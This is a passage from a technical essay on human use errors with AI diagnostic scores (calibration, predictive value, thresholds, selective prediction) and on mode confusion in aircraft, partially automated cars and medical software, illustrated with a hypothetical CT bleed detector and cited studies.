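*Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics* illustrates the first mistake with hypothetical software that looks for lymphoma in dogs. Its output runs from 0 to 1, and a vet who sees 0.8 might conclude that the dog has an 80% chance of lymphoma. That conclusion is safe only if the output is calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often the condition is present. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a 90% chance of rain on many days, when it rains on only 70% of them. Such overconfidence is common in neural networks.

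A team can check the CT tool by grouping past scans by score and counting the bleeds. In the earlier example with 50 bleeds in 1,000 scans, the tool flags 45 of the bleeds (90%) and 95 of the clear scans (10%). If it flags every scan that scores 0.5 or more, the results might look like this:

| Score | Flagged? | Scans | Bleeds | Share with bleeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | No | 800 | 2 | 0.25% |
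| 0.4 to 0.49 | No | 60 | 3 | 5% |
| 0.5 to 0.59 | Yes | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| 0.6 to 0.69 | Yes | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| 0.7 to 0.79 | Yes | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| 0.8 to 0.89 | Yes | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 0.9 to 1 | Yes | 20 | 16 | 80% |

The scores rank the scans sensibly, but a score just above 0.6 means about a 20% chance of bleeding. Row 7 lists the danger that the reader gives too little weight to a correct flag, but with these figures the reader would instead give too much weight to a false one. The team can't fill in the harm for row 7 until it has measured calibration.

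Engineers often reduce such a table to one number, the expected calibration error. It is the average gap between score and outcome, weighted by the number of cases in each band:

error = Σ (cases in band / all cases) × |share with the condition − average score|

The error is 38 percentage points for the 140 flagged scans, if we take the middle of each band as its average score. Over all 1,000 scans, it is about 9 points if the 800 lowest scores average 0.02. A manufacturer could truthfully report the smaller figure, even though readers see scores only on flagged scans.

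Correcting the scores is fairly easy with enough past cases. Nizri and colleagues trained a network to forecast rain, then fitted a rising curve that converted its raw scores into observed rates of rain. The calibration error fell from 8.9 points to 0.8, while accuracy barely changed. The safeguard in row 7 is a simple version of this correction. It replaces the score with the share of past scans at that score that showed bleeding.

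### When bleeding is rare

A reader who hears that the tool is right about 90% of bleeds and 90% of clear scans may expect about 90% of flags to be real. The true share, called the positive predictive value, also depends on how many patients are bleeding:

| Per 1,000 scans | 50 bleeds | 10 bleeds |
|---|---|---|
| True flags | 45 | 9 |
| False flags | 95 | 99 |
| All flags | 140 | 108 |
| Share of flags that are real | 32% | 8% |
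| Bleeds among unflagged scans | 5 of 860 | 1 of 892 |

The tool is equally accurate in both columns. The second hospital has fewer bleeds to find and slightly more scans without a bleed that the tool could flag by mistake.

Real detectors do somewhat better. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* cites studies in which they found 92% to 98.1% of bleeds and correctly cleared 89.7% to 96% of scans without one. But *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis, estimates that only 49.6% to 60.8% of flags among unselected emergency patients are correct.

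According to the same meta-analysis, 35% to 37% of patients in high-risk groups, such as trauma patients, have bleeding. If 350 of 1,000 scans showed bleeding, 83% of the CT tool's flags would be correct. A radiologist who moves from trauma scans to routine scans should therefore trust the tool's flags much less, even though they look the same on the screen.

When bleeds are rare, a blank display also looks more impressive than it is. At the hospital with 10 bleeds, 99.9% of unflagged scans are clear, but so are 99% of all scans.

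### The threshold

In the calibration table, 10% of scans just above the threshold show bleeding, compared with 5% just below it. The reader sees a coloured area and a score only for scans above the threshold. Three of the five missed bleeds fall in the band just below it, so a reader who treats all unflagged scans as safe loses the useful distinction between a score of 0.49 and one of 0.02.

People may also assume that 0.5 is the natural threshold. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* compared ways of predicting deaths among intensive-care patients with brain haemorrhage. The best threshold was well below 0.5 for a conventional machine-learning model and between 0.74 and 0.88 for the language models.

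*Predictive accuracy of a general-purpose artificial intelligence model for cut-out* tested whether ChatGPT could predict cut-out, a complication of hip-fracture surgery in which the metal fixation cuts through the bone. Of 989 cases, only 18 received a probability of 70% or more, and none of those was a true cut-out, so a surgeon who acted only on probabilities that high would have caught none of the complications. When ChatGPT gave yes-or-no answers instead, they were consistent with a threshold of about 25% to 35%.

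Even when a model's risk estimates are well calibrated, someone has to decide what percentage should prompt action. In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, a model's estimates tracked outcomes fairly closely, with calibration slopes of 0.81 to 0.97 against an ideal of 1. Yet the cut-offs that best separated patients with and without the complication were only 32% to 35%.

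### Confident wording

If a later version of the CT tool added a written summary, readers would judge the tool's confidence from the wording as well as the score. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 participants to estimate how likely answers from language models, now several generations old, were to be correct. With the models' default explanations, participants overestimated accuracy. Longer explanations raised their confidence further, even when the answers were no more accurate.

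Participants judged better when the wording matched the model's internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers. This supports showing uncertainty, provided the confidence measure behind the wording is reliable. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), models that got only 16% to 29% of difficult multiple-choice questions right stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. Their stated confidence was also 25 to 60 points above their internal probabilities, so asking a model for its confidence may be less reliable than calculating it from those probabilities. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) found that language models also remained highly confident when clinical information was missing or ambiguous.

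Citations can have a similar effect to confident wording. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then looked at a tool's answer and judged whether its sources supported it. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the physician had been right and the tool was wrong, physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the tool, and in only 8 of 23 if at least one did.

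The physicians had some reason to trust citations, since the tool was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters found a supporting source and on 65.8% of the others. But the physicians themselves judged which cases were supported, so some may have found support because the answer had already persuaded them.

### What people do with a displayed score

*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) tested confidence scores with 28 professionals involved in breast-cancer care, who diagnosed ultrasound images with help from a model that was 81% accurate. Low scores made them agree with the model less and take longer, as a designer would want. High scores increased their trust but led them to over-rely on the model, and their diagnostic accuracy fell.

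A wrong risk percentage can lead trainees to recommend the wrong management. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 written breast-imaging cases, each with a line stating the "AI estimated malignancy risk". The misleading estimates differed from the sound ones by 33 to 80 percentage points. Residents in their first three years recommended the right management in 77.3% of cases with sound estimates and 45.3% with misleading ones. For cancers, the figures were 92% and 48%. More advanced residents did almost as well with misleading estimates (89.3%) as with sound ones (90.7%). The percentage may not account for the whole effect, because each estimate came with a written interpretation that agreed with it.

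More detail doesn't necessarily make people more careful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, asked 192 people without medical jobs to answer eight medical questions with a language model's help. Half of the model's answers were wrong. Participants' accuracy was 65.7% without an uncertainty display and 61.7% to 64.8% with one of three displays. The difference was not statistically significant.

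People agreed with the model in 73.0% of answers when uncertain words were coloured, compared with 67.4% when they were not. A diagram showing the uncertainty of each reasoning step made people less likely to open the model's links or search the web. They may have felt that the diagram made further checking unnecessary.

Some evidence also supports displaying scores. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2020 medical study by Tschandl and colleagues in which AI help with confidence scores improved diagnostic accuracy more than AI help without them. In the 2026 paper's own question-answering experiment, however, the AI's confidence only weakly predicted whether people switched answers.

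With practice, people can correct for bad confidence scores. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 participants each made 50 judgements about whether an AI was right, based on its confidence score. After each judgement, they learned whether the AI had been right.

| AI's confidence scores | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
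| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so high scores meant likely errors | 42% | 69% |

People who saw scores that were consistently too high or too low ended up about as accurate as those who saw standard scores, but 44% of participants never learned to use the reversed scale well. Participants got immediate feedback, which few radiologists get, so a manufacturer can't safely conclude from these results that calibration matters less than consistency.

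Calibrating a model may also fail to change what people do. Nizri and colleagues asked 150 people how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity after seeing a rain forecast, and 175 how likely they would be to approve a loan. Decisions followed calibrated predictions about as closely as uncalibrated ones. The researchers then adjusted the predictions using a formula from prospect theory, a theory of how people weigh risks:

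w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here, p is the stated probability and w(p) is the weight people give it. With γ at 0.71, the value the researchers used, people give a stated 90% about the weight they should give 79%. The researchers therefore displayed roughly 90% when the true chance was 79%, and people's decisions followed the predictions more closely in both tasks.

People can follow a prediction closely and still decide badly. The adjustment would also be awkward in the CT tool, because a reader who believed the displayed number would answer wrongly if asked how many such scans show bleeding.

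### Withholding uncertain outputs

In selective prediction, the system withholds outputs that are likely to be wrong, along with their confidence scores, and leaves the decision to the person. Researchers have often evaluated this approach by simulation, assuming that people who receive no output behave as they would without the system.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician treated nine written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), any combination of these or none, and each condition had its own treatment.

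The first three cases had no AI predictions. In the other six, a model scored each condition from 0 to 100. The researchers had rescaled the outputs so that 50 was always the cut-off for a positive prediction. This made the threshold easy to find, but it meant that a score of 50 did not mean a 50% chance. Three of these six cases included at least one prediction that was likely to mislead. A group of 125 clinicians saw every score, while another 134 saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the scores likely to mislead.

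The researchers already knew the diagnoses, so they could withhold every wrong prediction. They also withheld a few correct ones, about 11% of the total withheld, to imitate an imperfect system. The results below cover only the conditions for which the model's prediction was likely to mislead:

| | No AI | Misleading predictions shown | Misleading predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
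| Patients without the condition who were treated for it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Patients with the condition who were not treated for it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions recovered part of the lost accuracy, and the remaining gap compared with working without AI was not statistically significant. All of the improvement came from fewer unnecessary treatments. Clinicians still left patients untreated about as often as when they saw the wrong predictions, and significantly more often than when they worked without AI.

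Before starting the AI cases, everyone in the withholding group also had to pass a knowledge check by picking the correct meaning of the message from three options. The correct answer was that the model might or might not have predicted that the patient had the condition, and that participants should make their own assessment.

Jabbour and colleagues acknowledge that some clinicians may still have taken the message as a sign that the condition was absent. Or the conditions with visible scores may have come to mind more easily, which could happen even to someone who fully understood the message. Clinicians who had used decision-support tools before left 2 percentage points more patients untreated with AI than without it, compared with 13 points for those who had not. That comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

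The withholding mechanism caught every wrong prediction, which a real one could not do. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may have contributed to later errors, but it would not explain why unnecessary treatment returned almost to its original level.

For the CT tool, the result casts doubt on the safeguard in row 3, which replaces a blank display with "not analysed". The label is still better than a blank, but a reader may take it as weak evidence that the scan is clear. Withholding doubtful results might reduce false reports of bleeding but lead to more missed bleeds.

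### What a knowledge question can test

Misread confidence suits the use-error table best of the three problems, because interpreting a score is a task with a right answer that a knowledge question can test. Each question below tests a different misreading, and the answers come from the two example hospitals:

| Misreading | Question | Answer with 50 bleeds per 1,000 scans | Answer with 10 bleeds per 1,000 scans |
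|---|---|---|---|
| Score taken for a probability | Of 100 scans that score 0.6 to 0.69, how many show bleeding? | 20 | 5 |
| Rarity ignored | Of 100 flagged scans, how many show bleeding? | 32 | 8 |
| Threshold taken for a boundary | Of 100 scans that score 0.4 to 0.49, how many show bleeding? | 5 | 1 |
| Blank taken for a negative finding | Of 1,000 unflagged scans, how many show bleeding? | 6 | 1 |

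For a tool that writes text, testers could show readers two versions of the same answer, one worded hesitantly and one confidently, and ask how likely each version is to be right.

The last two columns show the first weakness of this approach. The manufacturer writes the same table for all hospitals, but the right answers depend on how common bleeds are at each one. *TRIAGE*, a review of how to assess medical AI, points out that predictive values can vary between institutions even when a tool's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Even a score of 0.9 or more means only about a 43% chance of bleeding at the second hospital, compared with 80% at the first, so a radiologist who passed the test at one would badly misjudge the scores at the other.

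Answers can also go out of date at a single hospital. The FDA's draft on AI-enabled devices warns that changes to the systems that supply a model's data can affect its performance without users noticing. *Is a score enough?* (Bernstein, van Assen and colleagues, 2025) says that software updates can also change what a score means. It also says that radiologists may have to switch between scales during the day, since one mammography tool scores from 1 to 10 and another uses percentages.

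As a remedy, they propose that hospitals run each tool on their own past scans and show two error rates beside every score: the share of scans at that score or higher that were normal, and the share of scans below it that showed disease. In their example, with a cut-off of 0.2 for breast cancer, these rates are 98% and 0.24%. They present the remedy as a hypothesis to test.

Local figures are a clear improvement, but readers can misread "at that score or higher" in a new way. At the first hospital, 44% of scans that score 0.6 or higher show bleeding, so a reader might assume that a scan scoring just over 0.6 has a 44% chance of showing bleeding. The correct figure is about 20%. The 44% is an average that includes scans with higher scores, which are more likely to show bleeding.

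The share of bleeds at each score is easier to interpret but needs more data. The first hospital had only 20 scans that scored 0.9 or more. Of these, 16 had bleeds, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Narrowing that range to 74% to 85% would take about 10,000 scans in total, and a hospital with fewer bleeds would need more.

The other weakness is that a reader can answer correctly and still act wrongly on the score. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. After seeing its predictions, they answered only 49.8% of questions correctly, so they evidently rejected much of its correct advice. The more confident they were beforehand, the less likely they were to adopt a conflicting recommendation.

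Asking readers how confident they feel would not show whether they have misread a confidence score. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people felt more confident in their decisions when the AI displayed high certainty. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), nurse schedulers felt less confident when a forecast included its uncertainty, but their confidence was not significantly related to how well they did the task.

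The CT table therefore needs two rows for the score. One covers what the reader believes, and each hospital can test it with a question based on its own figures. The other covers what the reader does, such as "Reader accepts a false flag because it scores 0.95". To test that row, the team could show two groups of readers the same falsely flagged scan, scored 0.55 for one group and 0.95 for the other, and compare their reports.

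## Mode confusion in vehicles and medical devices

A machine's mode can be harder to notice than a score that a radiologist misreads, because the mode may appear only as a small symbol and can change while the user is attending to something else. Researchers first studied the resulting mode confusion in aircraft cockpits and later in cars. Medical software with adjustable settings creates the same conditions.

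### How pilots lose track

In early automated systems, a mode changed only when the operator changed it. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe cockpits where modes can also change without the pilot changing them. The flight management system, which can fly an aircraft from take-off to landing, changes mode when the aircraft reaches a programmed altitude, or to stop the pilot from putting the aircraft into an unsafe state.

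The same control can also have different effects at different times. Before a crash at Bangalore in 1990, a pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. At that point, the selection started a mode called "open descent", which set the engines to idle and ignored any programmed altitude limits. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not know the aircraft was so close to the earlier target, so he had no reason to check for a mode change. The crew discovered the problem 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

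Weak feedback makes mode changes harder to notice. In one aircraft, pilots used the same display to enter either a vertical speed or an angle of descent. A speed of 2,500 feet per minute and an angle of 2.5 degrees looked almost the same, so pilots had to check a separate indication to know which they had entered.

*Mode Error in Supervisory Control* defines a mode error as carrying out an intention in a way that would suit one mode when the device is in another. The error requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a system that interprets the same input differently in different modes. Sarter and Woods add that highly automated systems also allow errors of omission, because a pilot who is wrong about the mode may fail to intervene.

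In a simulator study of 20 airline pilots, 13 did not realise during an aborted take-off that the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, was controlling thrust, so they did not switch it off. Three pilots could describe the active modes afterwards but had not used that knowledge at the time, so they would have answered a knowledge question correctly. Only four managed the automation entirely correctly, and one of those was following standard procedure without understanding what the automation was doing, so an observer would have judged that pilot competent.

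### Drivers with several levels of automation

Engineers classify driving automation by level. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the car does all the driving in certain conditions, and the driver can look away until the car signals them to take over. Some cars now offer both levels as well as manual driving.

In *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025) observed 16 drivers on a public highway in Gothenburg. The drivers used a modified Volvo with manual, Level 2 and Level 3 modes, although in Level 3 a person hidden in the back seat was driving. Before setting off, the drivers heard an explanation of each mode, including the need to keep their hands on the wheel in Level 2.

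| What happened | Drivers | Occasions |
|---|---|---|
| Took hands off the wheel in Level 2 | 5 | 11 |
| Switched Level 2 off without meaning to | 3 | 6 |
| Were unsure of the mode after taking over from Level 3 | 3 | 3 |

Two of the three drivers in the last row had been using Level 2 before Level 3 and expected the car to return to Level 2, but it switched to manual driving. All three cases occurred at the driver's first takeover request, so practice may end this confusion quickly. But some drivers who had accidentally switched off Level 2 did so again, because they could see that it was off without knowing why.

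The hands-off cases are harder to interpret because the driver may think the car is in Level 3, may know it is in Level 2 but be testing its steering, or may be ignoring the instructions. In two of the 11 cases, the driver's hands were hovering near the wheel, which suggests the driver was testing the steering. Plum and Shi (2025), in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, question how well mode awareness is measured, since researchers often infer what drivers understand from how they behave. For example, a driver who keeps both hands on the wheel out of habit would appear to be aware of the mode even if they were not.

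Earlier road studies with a Tesla Model S found similar confusion. In a 2020 study by Wilson and colleagues, drivers believed the car was steering when it was only controlling its speed, or doing neither. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti et al., 2025) reports that these drivers often discovered the mistake from the car's behaviour or a researcher's prompt rather than from the display. None of the confusion in these Tesla studies led to a hazard.

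### Two fatal crashes in hands-free mode

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars hit stationary vehicles on US highways, killing three people. Both cars were in the hands-free mode of BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that also has a mode in which drivers must hold the wheel. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

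In San Antonio, the driver was distracted by the car's infotainment screen and relied too much on the automation. The NTSB blamed the Philadelphia crash on the driver's impairment from alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and on distraction, probably by a phone. It attributed the distraction to the driver's overreliance on and misuse of the hands-free system. The driver was also driving about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone.

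Hands-free mode was on in both cars, so a driver who believed it was on would have been right. Under a narrow definition, neither crash involved mode confusion. Van der Ploeg and colleagues use a broader definition that includes misjudging what a mode means for safety, such as by assuming that hands-free driving requires less attention to the road. But a driver who knows that it doesn't can still look at a screen, so the crashes are weak evidence of a false belief.

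One car's driver-monitoring system reset its distraction timer after even a brief glance at the road, and it could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. Drivers may take the absence of an alert as feedback that they are paying enough attention, much as a radiologist may take a blank display as a sign that a scan is clear.

### Why every row can look right

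Van der Ploeg and colleagues tested a BMW 740d on roads around Düsseldorf for the Dutch government. The car has an assisted mode that requires hands on the wheel and a "plus" mode that does not. The team assumed from the manual that the car would switch to "plus" by itself when conditions allowed. On the road, they found that the dashboard shows that the mode is ready, and the driver then starts it by letting go of the wheel.

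In a use-error table, the entry "Driver lets go of the wheel" would be a mistake in one state of the car and correct in another. A table organised by task has no obvious place to record that difference.

The accelerator caused a similar problem in the car's Level 3 mode. Slow traffic ahead began to speed up, and the car signaled the driver to take over. The driver pressed the accelerator to the floor, but nothing happened. In Level 3, the accelerator works only if the driver is holding the wheel, and the driver was touching it too lightly for the car to detect. Pressing the accelerator was a sensible response to the widening gap ahead, and it would have worked in manual mode.

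A team could add a row for each of these cases now that someone has found them. Finding them in advance is harder, because an analyst who works through the tasks one at a time asks what the driver could do wrong at each step, and a confused driver may do every step correctly for the mode they believe the car is in. The analyst also needs to know how the car reached its current mode and what the driver noticed as it did.

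### Running two models side by side

In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) proposes building two models, one of the machine and one of what its user believes about it. Each model lists states and the events that lead from one state to another. A program then runs every possible sequence of events through both models and reports any sequence on which the models differ.

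Rushby's example comes from a flight simulator. A crew had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet, and the captain set the autopilot to level off there. Shortly after the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the autopilot automatically entered a mode for levelling off smoothly, which disarmed the setting that limited the climb. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb, which cancelled the levelling-off mode. The aircraft was now climbing with no limit, and the only sign was a small window on the display that had gone blank. After the captain remarked, "Oops, it didn't arm," the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

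The captain had armed the limit correctly, and changing the rate of climb would have been harmless a few seconds earlier. Rushby's program found the fault in 0.24 seconds from a simple model of the autopilot and a pilot's likely belief that the limit stays armed until the aircraft reaches its target altitude.

The same method works on paper for a small driver-assistance system. Suppose a car has three modes. In Manual, the driver does everything. In Assist, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. In Pilot, the car drives and the driver can look away. The car changes mode as follows:

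| Event | From Manual | From Assist | From Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver presses the assist button | Assist | Manual | No change |
| Driver presses the pilot button when Pilot is available | Pilot | Pilot | No change |
| Driver takes over at the car's request | Does not occur | Does not occur | Manual |

The driver's model is the same except for one entry. Like two of the drivers in Gothenburg, this driver expects the car to return to whichever mode was on before Pilot. Running the two models together gives this sequence:

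| Step | Event | Car's mode | Mode in the driver's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Journey begins | Manual | Manual |
| 1 | Driver presses the assist button | Assist | Assist |
| 2 | Driver presses the pilot button | Pilot | Pilot |
| 3 | Driver takes over | **Manual** | **Assist** |

The models differ at step 3. If the driver now relaxes their grip, nobody is steering. The driver has pressed the right buttons and taken over when asked, so a table with one row for each of those tasks would show no error.

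The disagreement can also reverse. If the driver presses the assist button to switch Assist off, the car switches it on, and the driver now believes that the car is in Manual when it is in Assist. Novakazi and colleagues (2025) note that drivers make this mistake too.

### Repairs that create new surprises

The obvious repair is to make the car return to its earlier mode after Pilot. That would suit this driver but not one who expects to be in full control after taking over. In an earlier survey that Kim and colleagues cite, drivers preferred to go from Level 3 to manual. A team therefore has to test each design against more than one plausible belief:

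| Design | Driver expects the earlier mode | Driver expects Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Car always goes to Manual | Disagree if Assist was on before Pilot | Agree |
| Car returns to the earlier mode | Agree | Disagree if Assist was on before Pilot |

If the car asks the driver to take over because roadworks have covered the lane markings, Assist may not work there either. The designers would also need an exception for such cases, which drivers would have to remember. Kim and colleagues recommend a consistent rule that applies whatever mode was on before. The first design has such a rule, but its disagreement is more dangerous because the driver may stop steering. The car could keep Assist's steering on until it detects a firm grip, but that would require a fourth state and another run of the comparison.

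Rushby's autopilot example shows why the team should repeat the comparison after every change. Leveson and Palmer had proposed a repair for the climb problem. When Rushby added it to the model and ran the program again, he found that holding the current altitude would now disarm the limit. After fixing that, he found that pressing the button a second time to cancel the limit would not always stop the aircraft from levelling off. The two models agreed in every case only after a further change.

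The comparison can also test a display. Rushby imagined a forgetful pilot whose belief about the limit might flip at any moment, then added a light that shows whether the limit is armed. If the pilot checks the light before every action, the belief is correct whenever the pilot acts. Some displays give the user too little information for this. Rushby cites Degani and Heymann's work on an autopilot whose displays could leave pilots unable to predict the effect of an action.

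Checking before every action is less useful in a car, because the driver at step 3 may cause a crash by not steering, and then no action prompts a look at the dashboard. The two models need to match continuously, or the car needs to alert the driver when they might not. A sound could help, although Kim and colleagues point out that drivers in the 2020 Tesla study missed an unintended switch-off despite a sound.

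### What the comparison cannot find

Analysts cannot observe a driver's mental model directly, but Rushby argues that they need only plausible models, which they can take from training material or human factors specialists. This approach is reasonable for finding design faults, but the analysis does not show how many drivers hold the belief or how often it will cause harm. Rushby also acknowledges that the method does not cover problems of attention or of recalling the right model. For example, it would not have revealed that a driver might look at an infotainment screen.

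The model of the machine must also be accurate. The BMW's manual did not make clear which mode the car enters when Level 3 ends, which is the entry that matters in the example, so Van der Ploeg and colleagues had to find out by driving. A manufacturer has the design documents and could run the comparison before building the car, but an outside assessor may have to ask for those documents.

Real systems also give engineers far more to examine. In *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, Byrnes and Sturton (2019) found 52 transitions in which a system did not properly communicate its internal state to the driver. Engineers would still have to decide which of these matter, and a use-error table is a sensible place to record the harm, safeguard and test for each.

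### How vehicle rules treat the driver

ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard for functional safety, covers hazards caused by faults in electrical and electronic systems. For each hazard, engineers rate severity, exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the fault could cause harm) and controllability (how likely the driver or others are to avoid the harm). The controllability classes range from situations that people can generally control to those that fewer than 90% of drivers could control.

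Controllability has the same weakness as the detection score in an FMEA, because it depends on what the person believes. If the steering assistance fails, a driver who is holding the wheel can probably keep the car in its lane, but one who thinks the car is in Pilot may be reading a message. Engineers therefore need to rate the same fault separately for a driver who is wrong about the mode. At step 3 of the example, however, there is no fault to rate, because the car changed to Manual as designed.

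ISO 21448 covers this gap. It deals with the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), meaning hazards that arise when a system works as built but its design or performance is inadequate for the situation. Like ISO 14971 for medical devices, it includes reasonably foreseeable misuse. As van der Ploeg and colleagues explain, it divides misuse into two kinds:

- **Direct misuse** can itself trigger dangerous behaviour by the car. For example, a driver switches on a motorway system in a city, where it does not detect pedestrians.
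- **Indirect misuse** makes dangerous behaviour harder to control or its consequences worse. For example, a driver who should be watching the road is not paying attention when the car makes a mistake.

Mode confusion can lead a driver to switch on the motorway system while thinking they have selected ordinary cruise control. A driver who thinks the car is in Level 3 may also stop watching the road. The standard does not cover abuse, which van der Ploeg and colleagues define as use by a driver who cannot take over when necessary.

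To apply the standard to the BMW, the team drew each exchange between car and driver as a flow of signals. They asked whether the recipient of each signal might fail to perceive it, fail to interpret it or misinterpret it. These questions apply to the driver's commands as well as the car's warnings, so they also describe the accelerator problem, in which the car registered the pedal but did not treat it as a takeover. The team did not estimate how likely confusion was to cause a crash, so the analysis identifies possible causes without ranking them.

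UN Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems, including the BMW's hands-free mode. It requires the car to show the driver whether the system is active or on standby. Drivers need this information, but the road studies suggest that they often miss what the dashboard shows. The signals may also differ from those described in the manual. According to the BMW's manual, lights on the steering wheel would turn green in both assisted modes. The team enabled the lights, but during the tests they came on only for takeover requests.

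A regulation can contribute to mode confusion. Under UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, drivers can use the accelerator to end Level 3 driving only if they are also holding the wheel. This rule prevents them from switching the system off by pressing the accelerator accidentally. Van der Ploeg and colleagues suggest keeping the rule but adding a spoken or other audible warning that the driver also needs to grip the wheel.

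### Operating points in medical software

An operating point is the setting that fixes a model's balance between missed cases and false alarms, such as the CT tool's threshold. Suppose a hospital uses a threshold of 0.4 by day, when several radiologists can deal with false flags. At eight in the evening, the software automatically switches to 0.7 so that the trainee on duty gets fewer. With the scores from the earlier example of 1,000 scans and 50 bleeds, the two settings compare as follows:

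| | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged scans | 200 | 60 |
| Share of flags that are real | 24% | 57% |
| Unflagged scans | 800 | 940 |
| Bleeds among unflagged scans | 2 | 16 |
| Chance that an unflagged scan shows bleeding | 1 in 400 | 1 in 59 |

A radiologist whose day shift runs late keeps reading unflagged scans at the daytime pace. After eight o'clock, those scans are almost seven times as likely to show bleeding as during the day, but the blank display looks the same. Row 1 of the CT table covers an administrator who raises the threshold without telling readers. Here, the administrator may have announced the threshold schedule months ago, and the radiologist may know it but not have noticed the time.

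In its draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA recommends that manufacturers describe each setting a user can change, such as an alert threshold or a coloured overlay. The description should cover who can change the setting, whether it applies to one patient, a site or a whole hospital network, how users know which option is active, and how the setting might affect their decisions. If users or healthcare systems can change the operating point, the labelling should explain how end users can tell which one is in use and give the device's performance at each.

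These recommendations address the right problem, but a manufacturer could respond with a sentence in the manual about where to find the setting. A reader who doesn't suspect a change has no reason to look there. Even displaying the current threshold, the safeguard in row 1, may not be enough, because a tired reader may not see "0.7" as a reason to slow down. The software could instead display "about 1 in 59 unflagged scans shows bleeding" and require the reader to acknowledge the change at eight o'clock.

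To test this, the team could run a simulated session in which the threshold changes halfway through, then compare how long readers spend on unflagged scans before and after the change. Asking readers "Which threshold is the tool using?" during the session would test awareness more directly, but it would also prompt them to check. The team could ask only half the readers and use the other half to see what people do without a reminder.

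### Adding modes to the table

A team that wants to keep the table can add the active mode and the mode the user believes in to each row. One row for the small car would then read "Car in Manual, driver believes Assist, driver relaxes their grip", with a crash as the potential harm. This brings back the context that a plain list of tasks leaves out. To cover every possible mismatch, the team needs:

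rows = tasks × modes × (modes − 1)

The number of rows grows roughly with the square of the number of modes. The BMW has eight functions, from no assistance to Level 3. The task counts for both cars below are assumptions:

| System | Tasks | Modes | Rows for mismatched modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT tool with two thresholds | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Small car example | 4 | 3 | 24 |
| BMW, with each function counted as a mode | 10 | 8 | 560 |
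| CT tool with three thresholds and two on/off settings | 8 | 12 | 1,056 |

In the last row, three thresholds, an overlay that can be on or off, and a reading list that can be reordered or not give 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 modes. Each further independent on/off setting would double the number of modes and roughly quadruple the number of rows. Few teams would fill in 1,056 rows carefully, and many of the mismatches would be harmless or impossible.

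Comparing the two models can remove rows for mismatches that cannot occur. In the small car example, there are six possible mismatches between the car's mode and the driver's belief, but the listed events can produce only two of them. The car can be in Manual when the driver believes it is in Assist, or in Assist when the driver believes it is in Manual. With four tasks, that leaves eight rows instead of 24.

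The shorter list will miss mismatches if the list of events is incomplete. Suppose the driver presses the pilot button when Pilot is unavailable and does not notice that nothing happened. The driver may then look away while the car is in Manual or Assist, and the team needs eight more rows to cover these mismatches, which are the most dangerous. Drivers in the Gothenburg study tried to start Level 3 outside its permitted conditions 19 times, so a team that had watched people use an early version would know to include that event.

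## Other analysis methods applied to the same case

A use-error table starts from a list of tasks. Analysts can instead start from the commands and information that pass between people and machines, from a set of guide words, or from the ways ordinary work varies. Each approach reveals problems with the CT tool that are missing from the tool's eight-row table.

### Commands and feedback

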